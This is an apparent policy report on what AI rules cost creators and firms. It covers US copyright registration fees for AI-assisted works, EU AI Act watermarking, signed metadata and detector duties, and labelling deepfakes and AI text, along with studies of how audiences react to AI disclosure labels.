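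A new fee schedule takes effect on 5 January 2027, according to The Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026). *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 20* (Brachmann, 2026) reported that the Office had reduced some of the increases, so the final fees may be lower than those in the last column.

Few photographers would face the full $32,500. If only 50 of a photographer's 500 images contain enough AI material to require disclosure, she can register the other 450 as a group and file 50 separate applications, for a total of $3,305. That is still about 60 times the fee for registering all 500 as one group.

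Copyright Office officials said in the webinar that someone who uses AI to alter a photograph can register the original, even if she only ever publishes the altered version. They explained, using the example of a translated book, that anyone who copies the later version also copies the human work in it. A photographer who keeps her original files may therefore be able to register all 500 originals as one group for $55, without disclosing any AI use.

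This solves the problem for most people who start with a photograph. It doesn't help an artist who paints over an AI-generated image, because no earlier human version exists. It also leaves out any creative work a photographer does by hand after the AI edits the photo.

It isn't certain that the group forms exclude AI-assisted works. At the webinar, an official mentioned that all the Office's applications have a Limitation of Claim screen, where an applicant could presumably disclose AI material. But he was explaining how to fill in that screen and did not withdraw the written instruction to use the Standard Application. Anyone with hundreds of AI-assisted images would do well to ask the Office before paying for separate applications.

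The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Two-Dimensional Artwork* (2025) has since given artists the option to register up to 20 works together if the works were published in the same calendar year. The Office first proposed allowing only ten works published within 30 days, but it relaxed both limits after public comments.

The group registration option took effect in February 2026 and costs $85, or $4.25 per work for a full group of 20, compared with $65 for a separate application. It has its own online form, and there is no clear sign that the Office has exempted it from the 2023 instruction to use the Standard Application for AI-assisted works.

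### A studio and a freelancer

Some of the burden of disclosure is fixed, because every applicant has to learn the rules and a cautious one will also pay for legal advice on where the de minimis line falls. Advice that costs $2,000 a year adds $100 per work for a freelancer who registers 20 works a year and $1 per work for a studio that registers 2,000. A freelancer can reduce this expense by relying on the Office's free examples and its offer to sort out unclear applications, but she then bears the risk of getting the disclosure wrong.

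Record-keeping probably favors individual creators over large companies. A freelancer generally knows which parts of an image she made herself. A studio has to find out from its employees and contractors, some of whom may not remember or may prefer not to say, though it can buy software to track this.

Filing fees depend on the number of works, so the share of revenue they take depends mostly on how much each work earns. A film with AI-generated effects needs one $65 application whether it earns $10,000 or $100 million. A photographer whose 500 AI-assisted images earn $100 each would spend $32,500 of that $50,000 on separate applications. A large photo agency whose images earned the same amount each would spend the same proportion. The fees therefore favor businesses that make a few high-earning works over those that make many low-earning ones, whatever their size. Film studios tend to be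 in the first group and freelance photographers in the second.

For many applicants, the choice of form makes no difference. Most copyright owners use the Standard Application anyway, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, so disclosing AI use means only writing a sentence and perhaps dealing with a letter from an examiner.

### How applicants respond to fees

Since registration is voluntary, an applicant who finds it too expensive can keep selling her work without registering it. The U.S. Copyright Office takes this into account when it sets fees. In *Copyright Office Fees* (2026), a proposal from March, the Office sought to recover more of its costs without creating undue barriers. The average proposed increase was 43 percent.

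The Office generally planned to recover more from services that large companies use and less from those that individuals use. For example, it proposed raising the fee for registering a group of updates to a news website from $95 to $350. It expects companies to use such services almost as often when fees rise. The extra revenue could subsidize the group options that individuals use. If the Standard Application rule does shut AI-assisted works out of those options, the rule works against this policy.

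The proposal drew 81 comments, many of which raised concerns about individual creators and small businesses. After reading them, the Office dropped its plan to abolish the Single Application. NPPA (2026), which represents press photographers, objected to the 55 percent fee increase for groups of photographs. It predicted that photographers who register a lot of work would file less often or stop, and cited a survey by the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners. Both groups have an interest in low fees, and survey answers about a price increase are weak evidence of what people will do.

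Still, NPPA was objecting to an increase of $30 for as many as 750 photographs. If even some photographers would stop registering over that, hardly any will pay $32,500 for 500 images. Those who cannot register an earlier human-made version will mostly leave their AI-assisted work unregistered. A study of compliance spending alone would record no cost for them, even though they lose the chance to recover statutory damages and attorney's fees when someone copies their work.

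None of this evidence measures the effect of the AI disclosure rule on applicants of different sizes. A researcher could start by counting the registrations that exclude AI material by type of owner, but the count would miss people who never applied or did not disclose AI material. The fee increase in January 2027 offers a better chance to see how strongly individuals and companies respond to price. But APA has advised photographers to register their backlogs before the fees go up, so filings may jump in December and fall in January even if the new fees have no lasting effect.

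## What AI providers must build to mark their output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the cost of implementation.

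The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, turns those four adjectives into engineering tasks. A method is effective if people can understand the results of a check, reliable if the detector has a low error rate, robust if the marks survive editing and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works with other companies' tools. The Code's premise is that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online, so a provider that signs the Code normally has to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

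If a customer of the five-person start-up generates a realistic picture of a flooded railway station, the start-up has to attach a signed statement to the file, hide a watermark in the pixels and give the public a way to check for both.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. The best-known standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. The Code commits signatories to follow established metadata standards, which makes C2PA's the obvious candidate, though the AI Act does not require anyone to use it.

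When the generator produces the flooded station, it also writes a short record stating that the image is new and made by AI, and which tool made it and when. Software then computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record. The start-up signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and attaches a certificate tying the key to its product. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

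C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between a "valid" record, which is intact, and a "trusted" one, which is intact and comes from a signer on C2PA's approved list. The technique is weakest when a check finds no record at all. A screenshot copies the pixels without the metadata, and some programs drop the metadata when they re-save a file. The check then can't distinguish a screenshot of the flooded station from a real photograph taken with a camera that doesn't sign its pictures.

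A signature also proves only that nobody has changed the record since the company signed it, not that the record was true.

### What it takes to be trusted

The start-up can write signed records with free open-source software, but its product must pass C2PA's conformance program for those records to count as trusted. Applicants sign a legal agreement and supply diagrams and documents, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. They must also describe the product's security, including how it creates and stores keys. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, the company that issues the certificate then verifies that the applicant is a real business and that the certificate will go to the approved product.

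C2PA launched the program in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. The Code does not require this approval, so the start-up can sell its generator while it waits. Until it passes, though, anyone checking its images will see that the record is valid but not that C2PA trusts the signer. That may matter more to a little-known company than to Google.

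The certificate can be free. *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, SSL.com's sales page, offers an approved product one basic certificate for a year and 2,500 trusted timestamps. A record without a timestamp stops being valid once the certificate expires. The start-up in the earlier example, which sells 5 million images a year, would use up the free timestamps in less than five hours if it requested one for each image. It may not need SSL.com's timestamps, because the Code requires a secure timestamp but does not specify that it must come from an outside authority.

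Grove explains the offer in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*. As chief executive of SSL.com, he has an interest in more companies adopting the standard. He argues that standards stall when "the first step costs more than a small team can justify", and that much of the innovative work in this field comes from small teams with little money. But he does not estimate the cost of passing the conformance program. For a company of five, the staff time this takes probably costs more than any certificate.

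Some of the work continues after approval. Shanley (2026), in *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, lists the tasks of running a signing service, including protecting keys, renewing certificates, monitoring the system and keeping up with changes to the standard. Shanley writes for DigiCert, which sells a service that does all this, and so has a reason to make the work sound difficult. Still, hardly any of these tasks grow in proportion to the number of images, so they mostly add to the fixed cost.

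### The watermark

A watermark is part of the picture itself. Typically, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognize. The start-up can add the pattern to a finished image or have the model produce it during generation. A screenshot of the flooded station will usually still contain the watermark, because the pattern is part of what appears on the screen.

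A watermark can hold only a small amount of data, so it might contain just an identifier that links to the full record. People can then find the record even if someone has stripped the metadata. Compression, cropping or printing can weaken a watermark, and a determined attacker may be able to remove it. An attacker may also be able to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, making a real picture of a flooded station, for example, look fake.

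Signatories have to test for such problems before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests cover plausible attacks as well as ordinary changes, such as taking a screenshot, cropping, or printing and scanning. They must also measure the detector's error rate on both marked and unmarked content. There are no recognized benchmarks yet, so a provider can design its own tests or rely on those of its watermark supplier. Designing tests will be much easier for a firm with its own research team.

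The duties extend to marks that other companies have added. If a customer uploads a photograph with signed metadata and asks the generator to remove a person, the start-up should preserve that metadata as far as is technically feasible. Its terms of use must also forbid customers from deliberately tampering with metadata.

### When one layer is enough

The Code allows a single layer of marking for some AI systems built into physical products, if the output is mainly instructive and technical measures stop it from leaving the product. An example might be a machine that shows AI-generated operating instructions on its own screen and cannot export them.

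Plain text also needs only one layer. A paragraph pasted into an email can't carry metadata, so the provider only has to watermark it. Text in a PDF or Word file normally needs both a watermark and metadata, because the file can store metadata. Text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no watermark. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

A text watermark slightly influences which tokens the model chooses. In a simple hypothetical version, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model favors one half. About 50 percent of the tokens in human writing would fall in the favored half, compared with, say, 60 percent in watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 50 tokens would then have about 30 favored tokens, a count that human writing would reach by luck about one time in ten. A watermarked passage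 of 200 tokens would have about 120, which human writing would reach by luck only about three times in a thousand. A detector therefore wrongly flags human writing far less often when it has more text to work with.

Marking's effect on writing quality is another reason for a threshold. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). She added that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

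Uuk also reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects its text watermark to add no expense because it requires no extra tokens. This is the best available evidence on running costs, and it suggests that a watermark costs almost nothing to run. It doesn't cover what Anthropic spent on developing the method. If nearly all the expense is in development, watermarking is almost entirely a fixed cost.

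### A detector that others can use

The public can't use marks without a way to read them, so the European Commission's Code requires a detector for every type of mark a provider applies. The start-up can publish a specification that others can use to build a detector, offer detection software to download, run an online service, or use another company's detector. If the public may come across the images, people must be able to check them through a suitable interface.

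The detector must be free, although providers with fewer than one million monthly users may sometimes charge for very heavy use. Each result should show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Anyone who checks a file must be able to download a signed copy of the result. If people have to upload their pictures, the provider must keep them confidential and delete them immediately after the check.

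A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognizes old marks. A provider that built its own detector and goes out of business must give it to the authorities, so that they can still identify the images its system generated. Start-ups close more often than large companies, so the handover rule will mostly apply to them, but handing over existing software should not cost much.

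Opening a detector to everyone also lets an attacker make small changes to an image and recheck it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The Code encourages providers to limit how often people can query the detector. It also lets them restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because their results are less reliable than those of other detectors.

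### Finding the right detector

Suppose a journalist receives a screenshot of the flooded station. The start-up's detector would find the watermark, but she wouldn't know which company's generator made the picture. If 100 providers each ran their own detector, she might have to try all of them.

Signatories must solve this problem by 2 February 2027, using at least one of four methods:

1. They can adopt a publicly available standard access method, so that a single tool can send the image to the relevant detectors and interpret the results.
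2. They can add a publicly readable signpost to the content that shows which detector to use.
3. They can set up a shared detector with other signatories, which must be open to any signatory that wants to join.
4. They can use another method that achieves comparable results.

The third option looks best for a small company because it divides a fixed cost among many members, but it depends on somebody organizing the group in time. A signpost requires less cooperation, though the company must ensure that the extra mark doesn't damage the watermark. Whichever option the company chooses, it may have to redo some of the work, because signatories also commit to adopting better standards as they emerge.

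### What the drafters dropped

The experts published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, which the law firm Freshfields compares with the final version in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The first draft required fingerprinting and internal logging "where necessary", and the final version makes both optional. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, which the final version keeps only as one of the options for interoperability.

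Fingerprinting means computing a number from the finished image and storing it. The start-up could later compute the number for a suspicious image and look for a match, even if someone had removed the metadata and the watermark. But a match is only probable, and the start-up would have to store a fingerprint of every image it wanted to recognize. Making fingerprinting optional removed a cost that grows with output and spared small firms the fixed cost of building the system.

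Freshfields adds that the drafters softened the requirements for marking at the level of the underlying model, and now only encourage model developers to build in a watermark. This reduces the work for those developers, many of which are large, but may increase it for small companies that build on their models. A watermark in the model could have covered every product that used it, with the model's developer paying most of the fixed cost.

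The final version made the interoperability rules stricter by adding the February 2027 deadline. Overall, the changes probably reduced the total cost of compliance. Whether they reduced a start-up's share of that cost depends on how many model developers follow the suggestion.

### Which costs are fixed

The Code contains no prices. The table below sorts the tasks by whether their cost grows with use and includes the few figures that sellers and developers have given.

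| Task | Fixed or variable | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passing C2PA's conformance program (optional) | Fixed for each product | Grove describes a barrier for small teams but gives no figure |
| Signing certificate | Fixed for each product | Basic certificate free for a year from SSL.com |
| Outside timestamps (optional) | Variable, per image | First 2,500 a year free from SSL.com |
| Developing or installing a watermark | Fixed | No figure |
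| Applying the watermark | Variable, per image or text | No added expense for text, according to Anthropic |
| Building a detector and making it interoperable | Fixed | No figure |
| Running an online detector | Variable, per check | "Substantial operational costs" possible, according to the Code |
| Testing, record-keeping and staff training | Mostly fixed | No figure |

Most of the work is fixed and doesn't grow with the number of customers, as critics of the rules would expect. The exception that could hurt a small company is the online detector, whose cost depends on how many people check images. A company with only a few hundred customers could have to pay for a large number of checks, because one convincing fake made with its generator can reach millions of people. Offering the detector as downloadable software avoids this cost, because the checks then run on other people's computers.

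A start-up that builds on another company's model may avoid much of the fixed cost. If the model's owner already signs and watermarks every image, the start-up's main engineering task is to preserve those marks. But if its app crops each image or adds a logo, the original signature no longer matches the file, so the app has to add a new signed record. The start-up can also reuse its supplier's test results and documentation.

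No one has published a total cost of marking output for a small provider. The hypothetical €50,000 a year in earlier examples could be far too high for a start-up with a good supplier and too low for one that develops its own watermark and detector.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out that Article 50 does not exempt providers of open-source systems. But the duty to mark output applies to AI systems, such as an app that generates images. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the duty does not directly bind a developer that supplies only a model. Whoever turns the model into a product must then mark the output.

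Watermarks are also much easier to remove from an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can mark each image before the customer sees it. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software and can delete the step that adds the watermark. Training the model to produce the watermark by itself makes removal harder, but anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can remove the watermark.

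Signing is also difficult for models that users download. The model needs the developer's private key to sign images as coming from the developer, but including the key in the download lets anyone who has it sign anything in the developer's name.

The European Commission's Code makes some allowances for open-source systems and those that run on the user's own computer. Signatories don't have to guarantee the security of keys where running the system locally makes that impossible. Developers who release a system under an open-source license don't have to prohibit the removal of metadata and can instead advise against it in the documentation. Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral, which have all released open-weight models, signed the provider section.

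An open-weight model may cost a start-up nothing to download, but the start-up may have to arrange the watermark, the signing and the detector itself. A rented closed model may come with all three. The marking duty could therefore push some small companies toward models that large developers control, even if it never drives anyone out of the market. Free watermarking tools would weaken this effect, and the Code requires less paperwork from signatories that use open-source ones.

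### Who has signed, and who has not

On the European Commission's November list, 103 organizations signed the provider section. Of these, 56 also signed the labelling section, and the other 47 signed only as providers. The Commission said that about half of the early signatories were small and recent companies, but that figure covers signatories of either section, so we can't tell from this how many small providers signed.

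Some of the 103 signatories, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, are not in the business of generating content. The Commission also lets sellers of marking and detection tools sign. The list does not describe what each company does, but names such as ContentLens.ai, Label4ai and TrustOriginality.ai suggest that some of them sell such tools. Tool sellers benefit from the marking duty, so their signatures are not evidence that others can afford to comply with it.

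Signing is also easy. An executive emails a completed form to the Commission, and the company can withdraw later. A signature is still some evidence that a company expects to comply, because it has to accept every commitment in a section. A small provider that signed in July has promised to have an interoperable detector by February, and presumably thought it could manage. But a signature shows what a company intends to do, and is little evidence of what compliance will cost. A more useful study would track how many of the small signatories still offer a generator in the EU a year from now.

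A company can legally decline to sign the Code, but it must then show national authorities that its own method satisfies Article 50(2). The authorities will probably want more detailed information from it than from a signatory. The European Commission warns that the company may have to compare its measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. For a company without a lawyer, this could easily be more work than signing. Large companies can more easily defend an unusual method, although most of the best-known AI developers have signed.

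The European Commission says the Code adds nothing to what the Act requires. It plans to review the Code at least every two years, so each company will have to reread it and perhaps change its system.

### Since the grace period ended

Providers of older systems now face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't mark their output, as Jarovsky noted when the grace period ended on 2 December. There appear to be no reports so far of small providers withdrawing features or leaving the EU because of the duty, but three days is too short for that to mean much. A small company can block European users without announcing it, and one that is still working on its watermark has good reason not to say so.

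## Labelling AI content: the cost to publishers and the reaction of audiences

The labels that Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to use can burden a publisher or advertiser in two ways. Someone has to decide when the law requires a label, and some of the audience may trust labelled work less or not buy it. Deployers also had no grace period. The European Commission published its final guidelines less than two weeks before the duty began, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out.

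### What deployers must label

The labelling duty covers deepfakes and some published text. A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles something existing and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission (2026) reads "existing" to include a person or place that could plausibly exist. A deployer can make a deepfake without meaning to deceive anyone. Text needs a label if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The examples below come from the Commission's guidelines.

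| Content made or altered with AI | Label? |
|---|---|
| Video of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes |
| Product picture that makes the product look better than it is | Yes |
| Real car against an artificial background, with nothing misleading about the car | No |
| Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement for a cheese maker | No |
| Article on a lifestyle website comparing diets for a disease, with no human review | Yes |
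| Product description with no claims about health, safety or sustainability | No |
| Fantasy novel | No |

Much of what a small shop or advertising agency does with AI therefore needs no label. Adding a label is also cheap. Under the Code of Practice, the letters "AI" should appear where people will notice them without clicking, and the EU's icon is free. A video should show the label at the start and after any advertising break, while an audio-only deepfake should begin with a short spoken notice. Some platforms may offer a labelling tool that meets the legal standard, and deployers who publish there can rely on it. Most of the expense comes from learning the rules, which is a fixed cost, and from judging borderline cases, which recur.

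Deployers of deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a cinema showing a film with a digitally de-aged actor could print the notice on the ticket. The artistic or fictional nature of the work has to be obvious to the audience, so a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product needs the ordinary label.

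### The exemption for text that a person has checked

AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts; a spell-check or quick approval is not enough. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes, so a newspaper that clones its podcast presenters' voices must label the recording even if an editor has reviewed it.

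Suppose a newspaper uses AI to summarize its reporter's article about a town council decision. An editor compares the summary with the article, corrects a figure and approves it. The publishing company already accepts legal responsibility for everything in the paper and prints its contact details. The newspaper can publish the summary without a label and without hiring anyone. If it then uses AI to rewrite the approved summary for its app, the new version needs a label unless an editor checks that too.

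Suppose a woman runs a newsletter about the same council, with 800 subscribers, and has AI draft an issue from the minutes. Before sending it, she checks the votes and quotations against the minutes and rewrites what is wrong. Her name and email address are on her website. She qualifies too, because the guidelines refer to review by "one or more natural persons" and allow an individual to hold editorial responsibility, so she can be both the reviewer and the person responsible.

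If she signs the Code, she also needs a short written policy that names her as the responsible person and describes how she reviews text before publication. The policy can be proportionate to the size of her operation and, as Freshfields notes, she does not have to record each review. Established media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They may therefore not need to write anything new, whereas her policy might take an afternoon.

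The exemption from labelling clearly suits firms that already have editors, but the paperwork is too light to give them much of an advantage. The check that the exemption requires matters more. If the check takes an hour and a newsletter writer with 800 subscribers values her time at €40 an hour, it costs her 5 cents per subscriber. A newspaper with 100,000 readers would pay 0.04 cents per reader for the same hour. But writing the issue herself would have taken more than an hour, so the check uses up only part of the time AI saved her. She can also skip the check and label the issue, which is free.

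The reviewer must also have relevant knowledge of the subject, which is harder for one person to supply. The newsletter writer knows council politics but may not know enough to review an article about a drug trial, which a large newspaper can pass to its health correspondent. Apart from expertise, qualifying depends on how much text each reviewer has to handle. A website that posts 200 AI-written articles a day with one editor will struggle to qualify, whether the editor or a media group owns it.

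A publisher that qualifies for the exemption also avoids any harm a label might do to its reputation. The size of this benefit depends on how audiences react to labels.

### How disclosure affects trust

Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. They compared reactions to people and companies that disclosed using AI with reactions to those that did not. Investors trusted a company 18 percent less when they learned that AI had helped create its advertisement, and design clients trusted a designer 20 percent less. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people with favorable views of technology. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a publisher can't expect readers to overlook a label because the law requires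 it.

News labels seem to do more limited damage. A 2025 experiment with the British public, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, compared responses to a news article with a label at the end and the same article without one. The explanation given with a label can also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. Even so, people trusted the organization less than if it had used photographs.

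Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean lower sales, however. People may say they distrust a designer and hire him anyway because he is cheap.

### How disclosure affects sales

The crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose AI use on 29 August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used this change for a difference-in-differences study of 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after it. They compared AI-related projects, identified by keywords, with all the others. After the change, the AI-related projects raised 39.8 percent less money and attracted 23.9 percent fewer backers than the trend in the other projects predicts. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before.

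This is some of the best field evidence available, but the drop may not be entirely due to disclosure. Roughly 5,300 projects counted as AI-related over the two years, and only about 1,200 disclosed AI use, so many projects in the affected group carried no disclosure. If backers were also growing tired of AI during that year, their fatigue would be counted as an effect of the new rule.

Wang and Liang also ran four online experiments, with 266 participants in the final analysis, to find out which disclosures did the most harm. Willingness to pledge, on a seven-point scale, averaged 1.9 when AI did most of the work and 4.6 when it played a small part. It averaged 4.8 when the creator explained specifically how they had used AI, compared with 3.2 when the explanation was vague. Personal, candid wording also made people more willing to pledge, while effusive praise of AI made them less willing.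 A small creator can write a candid paragraph about her own work at no cost, and probably more convincingly than a corporate communications department.

Video games provide another source of field data. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by fragwyz, explains that since January 2024 Valve, which owns the online game store Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on their store pages. The games analyst Game Oracle examined nearly 10,000 games released between January and October 2025, about 21 percent of which had a disclosure. Games with a disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the rest, according to Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less*. The study used reviews as a rough substitute for sales because Steam doesn't publish most sales figures.

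After accounting for publisher, developer experience and type of game, Game Oracle put the gap at about 53 percent, PC Gamer reported. A factor the study didn't measure could explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds that a developer used AI and also cut reviews by 22 percent. A lack of money could plausibly do both, because a developer with very little is more likely to use AI art and less able to pay for marketing. AI art may also have made some of the games worse, in which case players were reacting to the game and not to the disclosure.

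The evidence on advertising is mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies, some using data from Meta, in which disclosure reduced click-through by 2.23 percentage points. If 10 percent of people would otherwise have clicked, a drop of that size would remove more than a fifth of the clicks. People saw the labelled advertisements as low-effort and assumed the products were poor. But the research company MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video advertisements with 900 Americans and found no such harm, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform, so it has an interest in the result. It also measured outcomes such as whether people remembered the advertisement, which could stay the same even if fewer people clicked.

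Disclosure had no detectable effect in the experiment that most clearly separates the label from the product. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, and AI designed others on its own. The three studies had 1,025 participants in total. Buyers tried each game and then said how much they would really pay to play it for at least another minute. Only some knew whether a person or an AI had designed it.

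Buyers who didn't know the designer offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's games. Those who knew offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They correctly recalled who designed the game 92.8 percent of the time, so they had noticed the information. The human designers' games also involved AI, so the experiment can't show how buyers would react to AI in a game they otherwise believed to be entirely handmade.

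The most likely explanation for these different results is that people use a label to guess at quality when they can't judge it themselves. Kickstarter backers pay for something that doesn't exist yet, so they must rely on what the creator tells them. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers had just played the game and could judge it themselves. If this explanation is right, free samples and trial periods should reduce the penalty, and small sellers can offer those too.

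### Unknown makers and established brands

Whether labelling favors incumbents depends more on who the penalty hurts most than on its average size. No experiment appears to have randomly varied the maker's fame while keeping the work and the label the same. Wang and Liang controlled for a creator's number of previous successful projects, but the creator's record was not among the features they tested to see what changed the size of the penalty.

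Their experiments do give a reason to expect unknown makers to suffer more. People who read that AI had done most of the work rated the creator's competence at 2.6 out of 7, compared with 5.8 when AI had done little. A newcomer may have only the project page to counter that impression, without the earlier work that a well-known studio can point to.

The Steam study contradicts the idea that disclosure protects the strongest sellers. Game Oracle found that the penalty for disclosing AI use grew with the developer's size and accomplishments, and that disclosure made no difference for low-quality games. Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* puts the drop in sales for established developers at 40 to 60 percent. Fans may expect handmade work from a studio they admire, while an obscure game with almost no reviews has little to lose. This is the only evidence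 here that separates developers by reputation. But the study didn't assign disclosures at random, and an accomplished developer on Steam may still be a small company.

A smaller penalty could also do more harm to a small firm, because a developer with a single game may not survive a bad launch that a studio with ten games can. The large studio can also avoid the label by hiring artists, whereas the lone developer may be using AI because she can't afford to hire one. She is therefore more likely to have to label her game, even if buyers punish both equally.

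### When a label helps an unknown seller

Disclosure could also help newcomers, for a reason the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then withdraw them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

The same could happen with guidebooks sold online. Suppose buyers would pay €10 for a guidebook by someone who has visited the town and €2 for one that AI produced without any checks. If half the books are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay about €6. An unknown author who needs €7 a copy to cover her work will leave the market. Once all the authors like her have left, the price falls to €2. A famous publisher can still charge €10 because buyers trust its name, so uncertainty about origin protects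 the incumbent.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines Amazon reviews, cites research showing that people penalize AI-written text when they believe some of what they see comes from AI and some doesn't. Amazon buyers can't verify who or what wrote a book, so they may suspect any title, including one that a person wrote alone.

If every unchecked AI guidebook carried a label, buyers could safely pay €10 for an unlabelled guidebook by an author without a famous name or an advertising budget. This is the best argument that a labelling rule can help small firms, but it depends on several conditions.

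To help human creators, a label has to give buyers information about quality that they can't get for themselves. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers could judge the games, and the AI's games were better on average, so honest labels would not have helped a human designer. Labels also have to cover the whole market. The AI Act requires a label on a self-published AI-generated book about climate change that nobody has reviewed, but not on an AI-generated fantasy novel. Fantasy readers therefore can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the book, so the rule doesn't help an unknown human novelist.

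Above all, someone has to catch false claims. A seller who leaves the label off an AI guidebook can charge €10 instead of €2 and gain €8,000 on 1,000 copies. If the fine is €20,000, cheating is profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 40 percent. When enough sellers cheat, buyers stop believing that an unlabelled book was written by a person, and honest authors lose the benefit of the labelling rule. Sellers who admit to using AI end up worse off than before, because only they accept the lower price that comes with the label.

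Even without fines, the risk to their reputation gives some sellers a reason to disclose their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. If disclosure lowers customers' trust in a seller by 20 percent and exposure lowers it by 30 percent, she loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Exposure is more likely for a famous studio, whose artwork thousands of fans check for signs of AI, than for an obscure developer, whose artwork hardly anyone examines. Newcomers who disclose their use of AI are therefore the most likely to face competitors who hide theirs.

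Watermarks may help catch sellers who hide AI use, but they can't show whether an editor checked a text before publication. Two newsletters could publish the same AI draft without a label, one after an hour of fact-checking and the other after none, and a detector would give the same result for both. Because the Code doesn't require a record of each review, an authority would have trouble proving which one broke the rule. Requiring those records would make false claims of review easier to catch, but it would add work to every issue of an honest one-person newsletter.

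## Documenting and registering AI systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, which most publishers, advertisers and artists never build. A newspaper that summarizes its articles with AI may have to label the result, and a start-up that sells an image generator has to mark its output, but neither normally provides a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, repeats a 2021 estimate that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications are high-risk. The classification depends on what the software does rather than which industry uses it, so in education a system that decides which students to admit is high-risk, but one that illustrates textbooks isn't.

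A 50-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants provides a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Using a chatbot to write its newsletter doesn't add to the firm's high-risk duties.

### What the recruitment firm has to produce

Some of the requirements concern the software itself. The firm has to check its training data for gaps and bias, make the software keep logs, give employers clear instructions, and let a human recruiter oversee the results. It also has to test the software's accuracy and security.

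The technical documentation describes the software's design, training data, test results and known limits in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the product complies. The firm writes this file for each product and keeps it for ten years after the product goes on sale.

A quality management system is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. *prEN 18286*, a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has clauses on identifying legal requirements, assigning responsibilities, planning for risks and setting quality objectives. At the recruitment firm, a procedure might state who approves a new version of the ranking model, which bias tests it must pass, and what staff do when an employer reports a problem. Unlike the technical documentation, the system covers the whole company, so a firm with ten products can spread its cost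 over all of them.

Before selling the software, the firm needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the product and the firm's procedures meet the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets the provider of recruitment software carry out this check itself. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has approved. Many medical devices also need an assessment by a notified body. A substantial change to the product requires a new assessment.

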